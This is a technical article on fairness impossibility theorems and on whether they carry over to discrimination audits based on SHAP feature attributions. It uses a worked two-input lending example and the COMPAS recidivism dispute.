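# Fairness impossibility theorems and discrimination audits based on feature attributions

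## What does an audit based on explanations measure?

Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use statistical models to predict what a person will do, and then act on the prediction. A discrimination audit examines such a model for unjustified differences between groups, most often groups defined by race, sex or age. The auditor may work for the company that built the model, a regulator or a university.

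Most audits compare outcomes. The auditor counts how many people in each group the model approves and how often it is wrong about them, then checks these figures against a standard of fairness. Theorems from 2016 and 2017 show that the main standards cannot all be met at once when the groups differ in how often the predicted event occurs. Another kind of audit has since spread, along with software for explaining complicated models. In these audits, the auditor computes how much each input, such as income or postcode, contributed to each person's result, and looks for signs of discrimination in those contributions. Whether the theorems apply to this kind of audit depends on what the contributions measure.

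### A lender with two inputs

Suppose a lender wants to predict whether applicants will repay a loan, and knows two things about each of them: whether they have a high income and whether they have a steady job. The model's output is a number between 0 and 1, the score:

score = 0.2 + 0.4 × (high income) + 0.2 × (steady job)

Each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so there are four possible scores. Suppose also that in each group, exactly 60% of applicants with a score of 0.6 repay, and likewise for every other score. No real lender's scores are this accurate, but the assumption ensures that nothing an auditor finds later can come from a badly fitted model.

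The applicants fall into two groups of equal size, group 0 and group 1. Group membership is the protected attribute, meaning that the law or the auditor forbids discrimination based on it. The formula does not contain this attribute. The groups differ only in income, which is high for 25% of group 0 and 75% of group 1. Half of each group have a steady job, and income and job are independent within each group.

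| Applicant | Score | Share of group 0 | Share of group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, no steady job | 0.2 | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Low income, steady job | 0.4 | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| High income, no steady job | 0.6 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| High income, steady job | 0.8 | 12.5% | 37.5% |

A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the predicted outcome actually occurs, which here is repayment. For group 0 it is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4. For group 1, with 0.75 in place of 0.25, it is 0.6.

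The lender needs a threshold to turn scores into decisions. With a threshold of 0.5, it approves applicants who score 0.6 or 0.8 and refuses the rest. In this model, the approved applicants are exactly those with a high income, who make up 25% of group 0 and 75% of group 1.

Income is also a proxy, an input that is not itself protected but carries information about the protected attribute. Someone who guesses "group 1" for every high-income applicant and "group 0" for everyone else will be right three times out of four. *On Explaining Unfairness* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual examples from practice: zip codes as proxies for race, personality tests for disability and résumé keywords for gender. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, dismiss "fairness through unawareness", the policy of deleting the protected attribute,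 as ineffective because a model can predict that attribute from other features. An input can be both a proxy and a good predictor, as income is in the lending model, and such inputs cause much of the difficulty in reading attributions.

### Criteria that compare outcomes

A is the group, S is the score, Ŷ is the decision (1 means approval) and Y is the actual outcome (1 means repayment). P(… ∣ …) is the share of people who have the property before the bar among those who meet the condition after it, and E[… ∣ …] is the average of the quantity before the bar over those who meet the condition.

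| Criterion | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Decisions (or scores) are distributed alike in all groups | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A = 1) |
| Equal average scores | The groups have the same mean score | E[S ∣ A = 0] = E[S ∣ A = 1] |
| Calibration within groups | Among people of a group who get score s, a share s has the outcome | P(Y = 1 ∣ S = s, A = a) = s |
| Predictive parity | Of those with a positive decision, the same share has the outcome in every group | P(Y = 1 ∣ Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 ∣ Ŷ = 1, A = 1) |
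| Equalized odds | True positive and false positive rates are the same in every group | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1 |
| Class balance | People with the same true outcome get the same average score in every group | E[S ∣ Y = y, A = 0] = E[S ∣ Y = y, A = 1], for y = 0 and y = 1 |

Demographic parity is also called statistical parity. The lender violates it, with approval rates of 25% and 75%, and also violates equal average scores, with averages of 0.4 and 0.6. A model can satisfy one of these conditions and violate the other. If everyone in one group scores 0.5 and the other group splits evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, both groups average 0.5, but a threshold of 0.6 approves nobody in the first group and half of the second.

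We assume calibration within groups for the lender. The table uses the definition from *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016). *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) studies scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend. It uses a weaker definition, which requires only that a given score, such as 7, mean the same risk in both groups, whatever that risk is.

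Chouldechova points out that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity, although the two criteria look similar. In the lending model with a threshold of 0.5, approved applicants in each group divide evenly between scores of 0.6 and 0.8, so 70% of them repay in both groups. If the threshold drops to 0.4, each score still means the same thing, but the mix of approved applicants changes. Group 0 has many approvals at 0.4 and few at 0.8, while group 1 has the reverse, so the repayment rates among approved applicants become 52% in group 0 and about 66% in group 1.

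In equalized odds, the true positive rate is the approval rate among people who would repay, and the false positive rate is the approval rate among people who would not. Hardt and colleagues introduced the criterion together with a relaxed form, equal opportunity, which covers only the people who would repay. Class balance is the corresponding criterion for scores before a threshold turns them into decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues state it as two conditions, balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class.

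The table's formulas don't use the inputs. An auditor needs only the group, the score or decision, and (except for demographic parity and equal average scores) the true outcome. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria oblivious. They count this as a strength because models are often secret, and using the inputs would require judgements or causal assumptions about particular features. But they also prove that no oblivious test can distinguish between certain situations, even when people would judge one fair and the other unfair. The protected attribute, the features and the outcome can depend on one another differently in the two situations and still produce identical statistics.

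In practice, the true positive rate is also partly guesswork, because a lender never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, cite missing outcome labels as a drawback of equal opportunity. Demographic parity doesn't need these labels, but Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, criticizes it because a model might lower a group's scores on one feature and raise them on another, and if the two effects cancel, the outcome statistics show no disparity. These problems motivate audits that examine how each feature contributes to the score.

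### Dividing one score among its inputs

A feature attribution assigns each of a model's inputs a number for how much it contributed to the model's output. The most popular methods are based on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its partners. Applied to a model, it divides the output among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the SHAP family of methods on this idea in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

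Suppose an applicant with a high income and no steady job has a score of 0.6. The average score over all applicants is 0.5, and the task is to divide the extra 0.1 between income and job.

When both inputs are unknown, the average score is 0.5. Revealing the income first raises it by 0.2, to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, since the job is still unknown and half of all applicants have a steady one. Revealing that the job is not steady then lowers the score by 0.1, to 0.6. In the other order, revealing the job first lowers the average by 0.1, to 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0 = 0.4, and revealing the income then raises it by 0.2, to 0.6. The Shapley value of an input is the average, over all orders, of the changes in score from revealing it, so income gets +0.2 and job gets −0.1.

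In general, let v(S) be the average output when only the inputs in the set S are known. With d inputs there are d! orders in which to reveal them, and the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = (1/d!) × Σ [ v(inputs before i, together with i) − v(inputs before i) ],

where the sum runs over all the orders.

The order of the inputs made no difference for the lender because the formula only adds, but it matters when inputs interact. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the example of a product of two inputs, both equal to 1, with a reference point where both are 0. The first input to change from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 0, and the second raises it to 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each input an attribution of ½.

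Exact calculation requires v for all 2^d subsets of the d inputs, which is generally impractical beyond about 20 inputs. Software therefore approximates, or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model. For a weighted sum like the lender's, Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut that applies when the inputs are independent. Each attribution is the weight times the input minus its average, which gives 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 for income and 0.2 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.1 for the job, as before.

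Shapley preferred this rule because he proved that it is the only one that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable partners get equal shares, a partner who never changes anything gets nothing, and shares in a combination of ventures combine in the same way as the ventures. The first condition is called efficiency, and for models it means that the attributions sum to the output minus the baseline, here 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.6 − 0.5. Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy, and others call it completeness. The proof takes v as given, but the person running the software has to choose it.

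### Baseline, sign and output

The baseline is the reference output from which attributions start. It is usually an average over some population, and the choice of population can decide what an audit finds. In Sarpong and Commey's product example, moving the reference point from (0, 0) to (1, 0) shifts all the credit to the second input, because only that input now differs from its reference value.

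For the lender, the natural baseline is the average score over all applicants, 0.5. Income then contributes +0.2 for applicants with a high income and −0.2 for the rest, and the job contributes +0.1 or −0.1. The average income attribution is −0.1 in group 0, where a quarter have high incomes, and +0.1 in group 1. A feature's attribution gap is its average signed attribution in one group minus its average in the other. Taking group 1 minus group 0, the gap is 0.2 for income and 0 for the job. By efficiency, the gaps must add up to the difference in average scores, which is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

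Now suppose the auditor compares each applicant with the average of their own group, 0.4 or 0.6. A high income receives an attribution of +0.3 in group 0, where it is rare, and +0.1 in group 1. Within each group, each feature's attributions average zero, so the attribution gap vanishes. The scores have not changed, but the difference of 0.2 is now in the two baselines, so an auditor who looks only at attributions will not see it.

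Dropping the signs also hides a difference between the groups. Analysts commonly measure a feature's overall importance by its mean absolute attribution, which is the average size of its attributions regardless of sign. For income, this is 0.2 in both group 0 and group 1, so in this sense income matters equally to both. The measure doesn't show that income mostly lowers scores in one group and mostly raises them in the other.

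The attributions also depend on which output the auditor explains. The figures so far are attributions for the score. If the auditor instead explains the decision at the 0.5 threshold, income gets +0.5 or −0.5 and the job gets zero, because having a steady job never changes the lender's decision at that threshold.

### Interventional and conditional SHAP

To compute v(S) something has to stand in for the inputs that are still unknown, and there are two main ways of supplying it. Interventional SHAP fixes the known inputs at the person's values and draws the rest from the population at large, whether or not the combination is a likely one:

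v(S) = E[ f(known inputs fixed, other inputs drawn independently of them) ]

Conditional SHAP, which some papers call observational, draws the rest only from people who share the known values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) ∣ the inputs in S have this person's values ]

"Interventional" refers to changing numbers in the model's formula, not changing anyone's actual income. Sarpong and Commey name confusion of the two as a major source of misreading in high-stakes uses.

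The two versions agree when all inputs are independent. The lender's two inputs are independent even with the groups pooled, so the numbers above hold for both versions. Real inputs are rarely independent, and researchers have argued about which version is right. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but approximated them by treating the inputs as independent, which amounts to computing the interventional version. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that this approximation is the correct concept and that attempts to "improve" it towards the conditional version are a mistake. The standard objection to interventional SHAP is that it runs the model on people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of work history.

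In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP values depends on the purpose, which is the most useful position for an auditor. They trained a model to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and reset up to ten of them, one at a time, to the population average. Predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is the change that resetting it produces, but it shows what interventional values measure. In a second experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the true genes because it spreads credit over correlated inputs,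 including ones that the fitted model had happened to drop.

Because conditional SHAP spreads credit among correlated features, it can give a nonzero value to an input that the model does not contain. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of mortality to US health survey data without body mass index, then included body mass index when they computed attributions. Its interventional value was zero, but its conditional value was nonzero. They suggest using conditional values to find models that depend implicitly on a removed sensitive feature.

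The same calculation works for the lender if group membership is added as a third input with weight zero. For an applicant from group 1, revealing the group before income raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.6, the group's average. Revealing it after income changes nothing, because the formula depends on the group only through income. The group comes before income in half of all orders, so conditional SHAP attributes +0.05 to membership of group 1 and −0.05 to membership of group 0. Interventional SHAP attributes zero to group membership for everyone. Both results are correct, so an audit report that gives either number without naming the version of SHAP is almost impossible to interpret.

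### Three inferences that auditors draw

From here on, we assume that whoever computes the attributions does so honestly, on the model that makes the decisions. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of the field, documents that people can also produce misleading explanations on purpose, but the problems with the inferences below arise even when no one does.

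One approach is to conclude that a model discriminates if race or sex receives a sizeable share of the score, and that it doesn't if the protected attribute receives almost nothing. Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020), in *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, even treat a negligible attribution to the protected attribute as equivalent to demographic parity. Their toy table shows the appeal of attributions, which can reveal a difference that the scores alone cannot. Two people from an advantaged group both score 0.9, from a baseline of 0.4. Race contributes 0.3 and income 0.1 for one of them, while race contributes 0.1 and income 0.3 for the other, and age adds 0.1 for each.

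They tried the method on COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. They had no access to COMPAS itself, so they trained a substitute model to imitate its scores, with race among the inputs, and the attributions describe that substitute. Race had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.05, compared with 0.01 after they shuffled the race labels at random. As a counterpart to equalized odds, they also compared the race attributions of Black and white defendants with the same true outcome. The two distributions were roughly eight to eleven times as far apart as with shuffled labels.

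Many models leave out the protected attribute, so auditors rank the features by mean absolute SHAP value and check where a suspected proxy falls. A high rank for zip code counts as evidence of proxy discrimination, and a low rank counts in the lender's favour. Auditors identify possible proxies from knowledge of the data. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020), for example, treats marital status and relationship as proxies for sex in a standard census dataset. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) criticises audits of this type because retraining a model on the same data can reorder strongly correlated features.

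The remaining inference compares attributions across groups. In the simplest version, the auditor computes the attribution gap of each feature and blames the disparity on the features with large gaps. The SHAP documentation's tutorial *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* demonstrates this on 10,000 simulated credit applicants. When the simulation understates women's incomes, women's predicted risk rises, and the gap appears in the reported-income feature. The sign of each gap matters as well as its size. In census data, *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) found that age and weekly hours disadvantaged women while marital status disadvantaged men, so the contributions partly offset each other.

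Mougan and colleagues compare whole distributions of attributions instead of averages. They say a model achieves equal treatment when the joint distribution of its attributions is independent of group membership. To test this, they train a second model, the inspector, to predict people's group from their attributions alone. They grade the inspector by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is chance. Ferrara, a co-author, concludes that an inspector that beats chance "proves that the model is treating groups differently".

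The three audits give different results for the lender. Group membership is not an input, so its interventional attribution is zero, and an auditor who checks only that number finds nothing. Income ranks first, with a mean absolute attribution of 0.2 against 0.1 for the job, and it is a proxy, so an auditor who checks the ranking against a list of suspected proxies flags the model. An auditor who compares groups finds an attribution gap of 0.2 for income and none for the job, and an inspector given the attributions reaches an AUC of 0.75, which is unequal treatment under the definition of Mougan and colleagues. Yet the lender applies the same formula to everyone, and its scores are exactly right in both groups.

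## Why can the main fairness criteria not all hold at once?

At the 0.5 threshold, 70% of the lender's approved applicants in each group repay, but its error rates differ widely between the groups. Among applicants who would repay, the lender approves 43.75% of group 0 and 87.5% of group 1. Among applicants who would not, it approves 12.5% of group 0 and 56.25% of group 1. A critic could cite the error rates as proof of bias, the lender could cite the repayment rates in its defence, and both would be using correct figures. A similar dispute over a score used in American courts prompted the modern work on the theorems.

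### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, on defendants in Broward County, Florida. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, its reporters matched scores from 2013 and 2014 to criminal records. They treated a score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction of reoffending, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had scored 5 or more. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had scored below 5.

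In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the developer, Northpointe (whose products now carry the equivant brand), "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. Its defence rested on predictive parity, meaning that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica's own tables support this, since 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants with such a score reoffended. A positive prediction harms the defendant here, whereas for the lender it means a loan, but the arithmetic is the same.

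*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the conflict back to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers on educational and employment tests proposed several definitions of a fair test and showed that these definitions could not all hold at once.

### Calibration against class balance

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved the result for scores. For the core of their proof, let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members who have the outcome, and z the average score of those who don't.

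If the score is calibrated within the group, a share s of the people who score s have the outcome. Their scores therefore add up to the number of them who have it. Adding over all score values, the group's total score equals its number of members with the outcome, so its average score is p. That average is also a mix of x and z, which gives

p x + (1 − p) z = p.

Class balance requires x and z to be the same in both groups. Call the base rates p₀ and p₁, and subtract one group's equation from the other's:

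(p₁ − p₀)(x − z) = p₁ − p₀.

If the base rates differ, x − z must be 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so x = 1 and z = 0. Everyone who has the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, so the predictions are perfect.

The lender is far from that. Applicants who will repay have an average score of 0.50 in group 0 and 0.67 in group 1, while those who won't repay average 0.33 and 0.50. Each group's two averages satisfy that group's equation (0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.4 for group 0), but the averages differ between the groups. On average, an applicant from group 0 who will repay gets the same score as an applicant from group 1 who won't.

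The proof holds regardless of where the scores come from. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that it covers human judges as well as algorithms, and it also covers models that use group membership as an input. It requires only one consequence of calibration, that each group's average score equals its base rate, and even this condition can be weakened. Smola and Smola note that Stewart and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion for scores whose average misses the base rate by the same amount in both groups. The conclusion still holds because the shared error cancels in the subtraction.

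COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities, so at best they meet Chouldechova's weaker definition of calibration. The impossibility still holds for such scores under a stronger form of class balance, which requires people with the same outcome to have the same distribution of scores in both groups, not just the same average. Smola and Smola show this by replacing each score with the share of people at that score who have the outcome. The new scores are fully calibrated and still balanced, so they must predict the outcome perfectly.

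### Predictive parity against equal error rates

Chouldechova's theorem concerns decisions. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of positive decisions that turn out right. The group has TPR × p × N true positives and FPR × (1 − p) × N false positives. Among positive decisions, the ratio of false to true is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for that ratio equal and solving for FPR gives

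FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

This holds for any group with at least one true positive. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must also differ unless both are zero.

| Group | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender, group 0 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Lender, group 1 | 1.50 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
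| COMPAS, white defendants | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 1.06 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

The COMPAS rows come from ProPublica's published counts, in which the base rates are 39% for white defendants and 51% for Black defendants. With equal PPV and equal TPR, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times that for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9 because the TPRs also differed.

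Differences in base rates therefore do not fully explain what the reporters found. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported that the bias "arises inevitably from the test's design". Chouldechova proved the narrower result that when base rates differ, a tool with predictive parity must have some imbalance in its error rates. The formula does not determine which rate differs. A tool could have equal PPV and equal FPR if it caught a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, though a realistic tool might not behave that way.

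### Demographic parity against the rest

Demographic parity and calibration conflict whenever base rates differ between groups. A calibrated score's average in each group equals that group's base rate, so the average scores differ too, and the groups can't have the same distribution of scores, as demographic parity requires. Even perfect prediction doesn't remove the conflict. If 0.4 of group 0 and 0.6 of group 1 would repay a loan, a lender that knew exactly who would repay would still give scores with those averages.

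The criteria conflict less for decisions than people often think. If the lender approves every high-income applicant in group 0 and a random third of those in group 1, it approves 25% of each group, and 70% of approved applicants in each group repay. Demographic parity and predictive parity therefore both hold. The groups now differ among rejected applicants, of whom 30% would have repaid in group 0 and 57% in group 1.

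Against equalized odds, the relevant quantity is the approval rate, which mixes the true and false positive rates:

approval rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR).

If both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), their approval rates differ by (p₁ − p₀)(TPR − FPR). With base rates of 0.4 and 0.6, a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, the lender would approve 44% of group 0 and 56% of group 1. When base rates differ, the approval rates are equal only if TPR equals FPR, in which case the lender's decisions are no better than random at identifying who will repay.

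This matters in practice because many legal and professional frameworks adopt demographic parity. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) recommends checking the base rates before enforcing demographic parity. But calculating base rates requires data on true outcomes, so an auditor who chose demographic parity because they lacked that data can't easily run the check.

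### Where the theorems leave room

Kleinberg and colleagues identify perfect prediction and equal base rates as two cases in which calibration and class balance can both hold. When base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as a score meets all the criteria, but identical scores are useless for choosing between applicants. More informative scores may or may not meet the criteria.

Chouldechova's formula allows another exception. A lender that approves half of the future repayers in each group and nobody else meets predictive parity and equalized odds without predicting perfectly, because its PPV is 1, its FPR is 0 and its TPR is 0.5 in every group. Few lenders can avoid every bad loan, so this exception rarely matters in practice.

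A more useful opening comes from applying different criteria at different stages. Reich and Vijaykumar, whose result *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) summarises, ask for calibration in the score and equal error rates in the decisions that follow from it. They also give the exact conditions under which a suitable score exists. The lender's score meets them:

- In group 1, approve only applicants who score 0.8.
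- In group 0, approve everyone who scores 0.6 or 0.8, and one in six, at random, of those who score 0.4.

The TPR is now 50% and the FPR 18.75% in both groups, and the scores are unchanged and still calibrated. This is consistent with the theorems because class balance still fails for the scores, and predictive parity now fails for the decisions, with 64% of approved applicants repaying in group 0 and 80% in group 1. The lender also refuses people in group 1 who score 0.6 while approving people in group 0 who score 0.4, which requires knowing each applicant's group. Overall accuracy drops from 70% to about 66%.

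### How much does a small tolerance buy?

Few auditors insist on exact equality, but Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem. If a score comes within a small error of meeting all three conditions, then prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. These approximations become exact as the error shrinks to zero, but the theorem gives little idea of what a tolerance of five percentage points would allow.

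Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that many models can meet several fairness criteria at once if small differences between groups are allowed. They first let false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy each differ between groups by up to γ. If the base rates differ by ε, the share of all combinations of error rates that stay within this tolerance is 4γ/ε − 4γ²/ε². For γ = 0.05 and ε = 0.2, that is 75%. The figure is less impressive than it looks, because these three criteria can all hold exactly even when base rates differ. For example, a model with a 30% false positive rate and a 30% false negative rate in every group is 70% accurate in every group, whatever the base rates.

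Their second calculation replaces accuracy with PPV, giving the set of criteria that Chouldechova's theorem does rule out. They found no simple formula, so they had a solver count the permissible combinations of values on a grid of whole percentage points. With no tolerance, only groups with equal base rates had any. With a tolerance of five percentage points there were many, even when base rates differed by up to 20 points, and the count was highest when base rates were near 50%.

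They then tested five real datasets, with 32 pairings of a predicted outcome and a sensitive attribute. For each pairing, the solver searched for a set of people to select that kept all three gaps small while 30% of the selections were wrong. It found such a set for at least one selection size in 29 of the pairings. One of the three exceptions was a Ukrainian school exam in German, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban pupils.

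However, the solver chose people using their true outcomes. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that a set meeting the constraints corresponds to some model, but that this model may only look up each person's row number. They leave open how to find a usable one. Their result shows that near-fairness on three criteria is mathematically possible, but not whether a lender's actual inputs carry enough information to achieve it.

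Keeping the gaps within tolerance can also require a lender to reject most of the applicants who would have repaid. Suppose two groups have base rates of 0.4 and 0.6, and the lender wants about 70% of approved applicants to repay and all three gaps to stay within five points. Chouldechova's formula then limits the lender's average true positive rate to about 29%.

Smola and Smola supply a general limit of this kind for demographic parity and equalized odds. In each group,

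|TPR − FPR| ≤ (gap in approval rates + larger gap in error rates) / gap in base rates.

The left side measures how informative the decisions are. For the lender's original rule it is 0.3125 in both groups, so any equally informative rule must have gaps that add up to at least 0.2 × 0.3125, or 6.25 points. The gaps of the rule with equal error rates add up to exactly this minimum. Its approval rates are 31.25% and 37.5%, compared with 25% and 75% under the original rule. A tolerance of five points for each gap would be enough for this lender if predictive parity is not also required.

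### A budget for unfairness

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, turn the impossibility into an equation. It needs only a score that is calibrated for the population as a whole:

class imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × [P(A = 1 ∣ Y = 1) − P(A = 1 ∣ Y = 0)].

Class imbalance is the weighted sum of two gaps in average score between the groups, one among people with the outcome and one among people without it. Miscalibration is the weighted sum of the gaps in outcome rate between the groups at each score. The weights are larger where there are more people and where the groups are more evenly mixed. On the right, the mean squared error is the average squared distance between score and outcome, and the bracket is how much more common group 1 is among people with the outcome than among people without it. If both terms on the left are zero,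 either the prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, which is the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

For the lender, the mean squared error is 0.2 and the bracket is 0.6 − 0.4, so the right side is 0.04. Elzayn and Goldin call this the total unfairness budget. The lender's scores are calibrated within groups, so the whole budget is class imbalance. The gap is 0.167 in each class, and each gap has a weight of 0.12.

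Suppose the lender stops using income, the proxy, and scores applicants on their job alone: 0.4 without a steady job and 0.6 with one. Both groups now have identical distributions of scores, so demographic parity holds, and the gaps in class averages shrink to less than 0.01. But an applicant who scores 0.4 now has a 30% chance of repaying in group 0 and a 50% chance in group 1. The budget has grown to 0.048, because the scores are less accurate, and miscalibration takes up slightly more than all of it. (The small class gaps now run the other way and count as negative.)

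Elzayn and Goldin found the same pattern when they applied standard fairness methods to COMPAS data. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and total unfairness rose as accuracy fell. They conclude that accuracy and fairness are better seen as complements than as rivals. This is true of the total, but the total is a signed sum, so a gap against one group can cancel a gap against the other. The total can therefore be small even when people in both groups are treated unfairly.

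The equation also shows that the impossibility depends on the outcome being yes or no. Suppose a lender predicts what share of a loan each person will repay, and the shares are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The model's only input is whether the share will exceed one half, and it predicts 0.75 if so and 0.25 if not. Group 1 makes up 90% of the people above one half and 10% of those below, and within each half group membership is unrelated to repayment. At each score, both groups repay the predicted share on average, so calibration holds. People who repay the same share get the same score whatever their group, so balance holds too, although the groups differ and the predictions are imperfect. The example is contrived because the model's input is a fact about the outcome. Elzayn and Goldin also give two conditions that together restore the impossibility: the group mix must shift steadily in one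 direction as the outcome rises, and average predictions must not change faster than the outcome does. The lender's model violates the second condition because its prediction jumps at one half.

### Should anyone aim for these criteria?

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that designers should decide what results they want from a policy and choose the policy that best achieves them, rather than pick one of the conflicting criteria and enforce it. They show that enforcing formal criteria typically leads to policies that are strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that people with a broad range of views would all prefer another available policy. In their main example, a college values both academic preparation and diversity, and imposing a popular fairness criterion can leave it with a class that is less diverse and less prepared than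 it could have had. They add that the spirit of the critique extends to constraints that only have to hold approximately.

The lender's rule with equal error rates has the same defect. Suppose a loan is worth making when the chance of repayment is above one half, and the lender also wants to lend more to group 0. The rule makes the lender refuse everyone in group 1 who scores 0.6, though those loans are worth making. If the lender approved them, it could also approve every remaining applicant in group 0 who scores 0.4 and still make more profit than before. Group 0 would get more loans, but the error rates would no longer be equal.

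The argument is strong against treating equal error rates as a stand-in for helping a disadvantaged group. It is weaker against the view that unequal errors are wrong in themselves, which has some merit. Chouldechova calculates how unequal errors affect penalties if courts give low-risk defendants the minimum and high-risk defendants the maximum. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the expected difference in penalty between Black and white defendants is then the difference in false positive rates times the range of penalties. With ProPublica's error rates and a range of twelve months, the Black defendants in this group would get about two and a half months more on average. They have done nothing to deserve the extra time, and a well-calibrated score does little to make up for it.

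Corbett-Davies and colleagues start from the consequences of a decision, so their approach also needs reliable risk estimates. The lender's estimates are correct by assumption. In Broward County, the measured outcome was arrest, which depends on policing as well as conduct. ProPublica cites researchers studying another risk tool who suggested that bias in the justice system may distort the measurement of "true" recidivism. The theorems hold for whatever outcome is recorded, so the criteria still conflict if the recorded base rates differ only because the police watch one group more closely. In that case, a score perfectly calibrated to arrests overstates that group's risk of offending.

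## Does the impossibility carry over to attributions?

The impossibility carries over in part. The theorems are about scores and decisions, and they apply to attributions only because some attribution methods divide a score into parts that add up to it. If the parts add up and everyone has the same baseline, a conflict between criteria for scores is also a conflict between criteria for attributions. If either condition fails, a calibrated model can show no attribution gaps, whatever the base rates.

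### The gaps add up to the difference in average scores

Write c for the baseline and φᵢ for the attribution of input i. By efficiency, each person's score is

S = c + φ₁ + … + φ_d.

Average this over group 1, average it over group 0, and subtract. The baseline is the same in both averages and drops out. With Gᵢ for the attribution gap of input i, what remains is

G₁ + … + G_d = E[S ∣ A = 1] − E[S ∣ A = 0].

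The SHAP documentation states this attribution-gap identity in words. It calls the right-hand side the model's "demographic parity difference", though it is a difference between averages, not between whole distributions. For the lender, the identity is 0.20 + 0 = 0.6 − 0.4.

The identity depends only on the efficiency property of the Shapley value, so it holds for correlated inputs, nonlinear models, and both conditional and interventional SHAP. If group membership is an input, the sum must include its gap. When membership is added as a third input with weight zero, the total is the same under both versions of SHAP, but conditional SHAP assigns a gap of 0.10 each to membership and income, while interventional SHAP assigns 0 to membership and 0.20 to income.

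### Calibration fixes the total

A score that is calibrated within groups has an average in each group equal to that group's base rate. Putting this into the identity gives

G₁ + … + G_d = p₁ − p₀.

We derived this corollary ourselves, in one line, from two published facts. If the base rates differ, no calibrated lender can satisfy an auditor who demands a zero gap on every feature, not even a lender who knows exactly who will repay.

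The corollary fixes only the sum of the attribution gaps. With d features, at least one gap must be as large as |p₁ − p₀|/d. If the groups' average scores differ by 0.20, a lender with two inputs must have a gap of at least 0.10, while a lender with 200 inputs could have no gap above 0.001. An auditor who applies a cut-off between those two values to each feature would then fail the first lender and pass the second, although the difference in average scores is the same for both.

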